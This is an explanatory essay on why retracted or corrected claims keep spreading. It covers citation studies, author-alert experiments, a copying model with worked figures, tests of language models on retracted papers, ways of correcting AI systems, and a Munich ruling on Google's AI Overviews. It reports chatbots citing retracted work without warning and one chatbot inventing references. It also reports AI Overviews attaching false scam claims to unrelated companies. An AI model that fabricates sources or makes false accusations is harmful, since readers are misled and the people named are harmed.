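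*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that 30% of the cited retracted papers received more citations after retraction than before. This is weaker evidence that retractions fail than it seems, because a paper retracted quickly has little time to collect citations beforehand.

Citing a retracted paper does no harm if the citation warns readers about the retraction, but few citations do. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages that cited a biomedical paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. Notorious papers are an exception. From 2011 to 2018, 72% of citations to Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism acknowledged its retraction.

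Claims from a retracted paper can also persist in papers that never cite it. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. Thirty-five later papers described its methods or results, and 161 more cited those 35. Twenty-three of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. A warning on the retracted paper would not reach the researchers who wrote those 23 papers.

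### Do alerts help?

If authors cite retracted papers because they don't know about the retraction, telling them should help. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested this with RetractoBot, an automatic email program. They randomly divided nearly 16,000 retracted papers into two groups. In early 2024, RetractoBot sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in one group, and none about papers in the other.

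Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in new citations. Yet 80.6% of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question had been unaware of all the retractions that RetractoBot told them about. The emails may have made no significant difference because they went to people who had already cited the paper, while many new citations come from people who haven't. DeVito and colleagues also suggest that warnings in reference-management software may already be reducing citations in both groups.

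Alerting authors has also done little to correct published texts. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues found 88 reviews and medical guidelines that relied on 27 retracted trials. They judged that the findings of 45 would probably change without those trials. They emailed authors about 86 of the publications, sometimes copying in the journal's editor, and received replies about 44. A year later, only nine of the publications had a correction. Writing to three authors instead of one brought more replies but no more corrections.

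*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* found 847 systematic reviews whose pooled results included retracted trials.

Alerts may work better where anyone can edit the text. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71.6% of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers needed repair because editors had added them before the retraction, or afterward without a warning. Half of these lasted more than 3.68 years before someone removed them or added a visible warning. Editors repaired citations sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them. Shi and colleagues did not assign the flags at random, so other differences between the citations could partly explain the faster repairs.

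### Why timing and reach matter

The copying model can show what a correction achieves if it reaches only the first faulty text. The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. In the model, an error made in the nth restatement has an average of (N ÷ n)^α copies by the Nth, counting the first. At the starting values (M = 0.11 and R = 0.2), α, the chance of an exact copy, is 0.712. If the blogger's post is the 10th restatement of the drug study, the expected number of texts with its error by the 1,000th is

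(1,000 ÷ 10)^0.712 = 26.5

Suppose the blogger corrects the post when there are 100 restatements. By then, an average of (100 ÷ 10)^0.712 = 5.2 texts contain the error: the post and about four copies. Between the 100th restatement and the 1,000th, each of these would grow into an average of (1,000 ÷ 100)^0.712 = 5.2 texts. Correcting only the post therefore prevents about 5 of the 26.5 texts that would otherwise contain the error, roughly a fifth, because the other 21 come from copies that already exist.

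The table compares this with earlier and later corrections, and with corrections that also reach half of the copies.

| Correction comes at | Faulty texts by then | Left at the 1,000th if only the post is correct | Left if half the copies are correct too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th restatement | 1.6 | 10 | 5 |
| 100th restatement | 5.2 | 21 | 11 |
| 500th restatement | 16.2 | 25 | 12 |

A late correction can make up for the delay by reaching more copies. A correction made at the 500th restatement that reaches half the copies leaves fewer faulty texts than one made at the 100th that reaches only the post. If the owners of all the copies corrected them, the lineage would end, however late the corrections came. But a new summary of the study could still leave out the 40 patients and start another lineage.

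The model does not include search rankings. If the blogger's post is at the top of the results, most copies will come directly from it, and correcting it will help more than the table shows.

The retraction data give some support to acting early. In the comparison by Kühberger and colleagues, papers retracted within two years of publication later had 70% fewer citations than similar papers. For papers retracted after that, the difference was 52%. However, these figures count only direct citations, not copies of copies.

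### Do language models recognise retracted papers?

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models that could not search the web the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models answered correctly for only 12% to 18% of the papers, although Thelwall had chosen papers that had attracted unusual public attention and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

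Many of the wrong answers cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the abstract, so the models seem to have looked for a notice in the text instead of using what they had learned in training. Even when a model gave the right answer, it usually got the details wrong. One correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductivity but listed data fabrication as a reason for the retraction, which the official notice does not. False alarms were rare. When given the full text of unretracted papers, the models called them retracted in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers.

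Models are even less likely to mention a retraction when nobody asks about it. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) summarises a test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers. None of the reports mentioned that the paper had been retracted or was in doubt.

Chatbots have done better in some tests. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and noted the retraction in 46. Grok 3 based 69 on retracted papers and noted the retraction in 32. DeepSeek relied on a retracted paper only once, mostly because it rarely found the right study, and it invented references in 82 answers. Naming a retracted paper was reasonable because the questions asked for a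 specific study, but the answers should have mentioned the retraction.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Each tool had five tasks per paper, ranging from giving an overview of the topic to explaining why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are designed for research, did not do so for any paper. SciSpace included a retracted paper without a warning in 8 of its 15 topic overviews, compared with 2 for Microsoft Copilot.

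Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools may rely on databases that their developers don't update often enough. A tool can therefore be reliable about whether a paper exists, as Tay found, but miss that it has been retracted.

All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better, particularly when they search the web. But many retractions are missing from the text that models learn from. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that peS2o, a public training corpus of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of 145 retracted papers, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

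### Correcting an AI system

A search company can remove a faulty page from its index, which is quick and requires no change to the model. This works only if the system has no other copy to retrieve. Gracia searched web pages for passages of EU law that the authorities had officially corrected, and found at least 124 still circulating in their faulty form. The confirmed pages were on 85 sites, most of them not the EU's own. Removal can also take time to have an effect. Some AI search platforms kept citing test articles after Liu and colleagues had deleted them.

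Alternatively, the company can keep both versions and tell the model which one is current. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording in 53% of cases, little better than chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When each version had a date and a label marking it as original or corrected, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest 65%. The labels made the task easy, but this is still the clearest success among the methods described here. It suggests that a search system should fetch the correction along with the page, since a strong model will usually use a correction that is clearly labeled.

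Blocking an answer changes only what users see. It can stop a harmful statement quickly, but the same claim may still appear in the answer to a different question. A broad block also removes accurate answers. If a company stopped its system from discussing the drug at all, users could no longer learn about the 40 hospital patients from it.

Developers can also try to change a fact inside the model. Model editing adjusts selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a question, ideally without changing anything else. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) lists four properties that researchers usually measure:

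- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer.
- **Generalisation:** it also does so when the question has different wording.
- **Locality:** its answers about unrelated subjects stay the same.
- **Portability:** it can use the new fact in its reasoning.

Model edits often do well on artificial tests, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that leading methods had limited effect under realistic conditions. It also cites research showing that editing can significantly damage a model's performance on other tasks.

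An edit can appear to work when the model has only learned to produce a particular word. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models with negated questions. For example, a model edited to say that someone's native language is English should not answer "English" when asked which language is not that person's native language. The results suggested that most of the apparent success came from such shortcuts. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes another failure, in which a model gives the new fact and then returns to the old one, so the paper's test counts an edit as successful only if the old fact is absent from the answer.

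Developers can also train the model further on documents that state the new fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes having a model write varied articles, papers and textbook passages about the fact, then training the target model on them. Without extra precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the fact when answering unrelated questions. A claim such as "The drug eases pain" would be difficult to correct with either method, because the developer has to add a limit to it instead of replacing one name or number with another.

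Retraining from scratch removes the error only if the developer first cleans the corpus. Gracia found that a public collection of EU law used for training still had the original mistake in 1,989 of the 2,082 passages (95.5%) for which a correction existed. For example, the French text of one directive set a minimum of one year for keeping certain records, when the correct minimum was two years.

The effect of such passages on a model's answers is less clear. When Gracia asked five models about serious errors that had been corrected, without giving them any documents, 45% of the answers that committed to one version gave the wrong one. But a model trained on the legal collection did not prefer the faulty wording more often than the general model it came from, so Gracia could not trace the wrong answers to that collection. A single AI model also made nearly all the judgments in Gracia's study,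 and a person checked only a few examples.

Adding corrections to the training text can reduce errors without removing all of them, as *Misinformation Without Triggers* found.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court Munich I ruled that Google was directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews (case 26 O 869/26). The plaintiffs were a publishing house and its subsidiary. When people searched for the plaintiffs' names together with words such as "scam", the overviews linked the two companies to subscription traps and other dubious practices. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the overviews had mixed in information about unrelated companies. One of the top results was a law firm's warning that did not mention the plaintiffs.

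Google argued that it only displayed other websites' information, so it should be liable only after learning of an obvious violation. German courts have long applied that rule to ordinary search links. The Munich judges decided that the rule did not cover AI Overviews, because the system writes and organises its own answer, and the answer here contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

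The judges also rejected the argument that users could check the links, because an overview reads as a complete answer and users generally have no reason to verify it. They did not accept that the duty would make search unworkable either, reasoning that Google could compare an overview with its sources and that people could still search without overviews.

The injunction covers only the disputed statements about these two companies. The judges applied German law and found that neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act barred the injunction. Vetrugno (2026) writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that they did not limit the order to Germany.

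The decision is also provisional, because it came in preliminary proceedings. Security Management reports that Google announced it would appeal, but according to TCI Law, it is not known whether Google did so within the one-month deadline. A related case may settle the wider question sooner. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm found a similar duty under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

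The case also shows how a block can work. After the plaintiffs sent Google a formal demand to stop, the same searches produced overviews without the disputed statements. But the injunction binds only Google, so if a blogger had already copied the accusation, the plaintiffs would have to pursue the blogger separately.

If higher courts adopt the Munich reasoning, search companies will have a stronger reason to prevent errors before anyone complains, which could lower the new-error rate, M. They might also remove too much. TCI Law warns that an AI system that avoids all negative statements about companies would be useless to someone asking whether an email is a scam. A publisher can sue over a false accusation of fraud, but the ruling offers little help against errors that harm no particular person or company, such as "the drug eases pain," because there is no obvious plaintiff.

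### Who keeps relying on corrected claims?

People may keep using a corrected claim because they never heard about the correction. They may also have heard it and still be influenced by the original claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The studies of retraction are mainly evidence of the first problem. Four in five authors who answered RetractoBot's survey had not known about the retractions, though those who already knew may have been less likely to answer.

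Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, model how a false claim can outlast its correction. People in a network hear the claim and may later hear from someone else that it was wrong. They share each piece of news only for a while, so the correction stops spreading before it reaches everyone. Some people then keep the false belief permanently, even though nobody in the model refuses a correction.

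In the network model, a later retraction works better because people pass on news of it only to those who already know the claim. This differs from the timing example above because nobody spreads the correction in the copying model. The network model predicts that well-known findings should be easier to retract, and citation data partly support this. Among 5,256 retracted papers, the more highly cited ones generally lost a larger share of their expected citations, although the difference between the two most cited groups could be due to chance. On Wikipedia, by contrast, editors were slower to repair citations to highly cited papers.

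A correction to a famous error may spread on its own, but readers of an obscure post about a painkiller are unlikely to hear that the blogger changed it. Citation counts can't show what those readers believe. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the faulty summary, sending half of them a correction a week later, and then asking everyone whether the drug would help a sore back at home. Comparing both halves with people who never saw the faulty summary would show how much of the false belief the correction removed.
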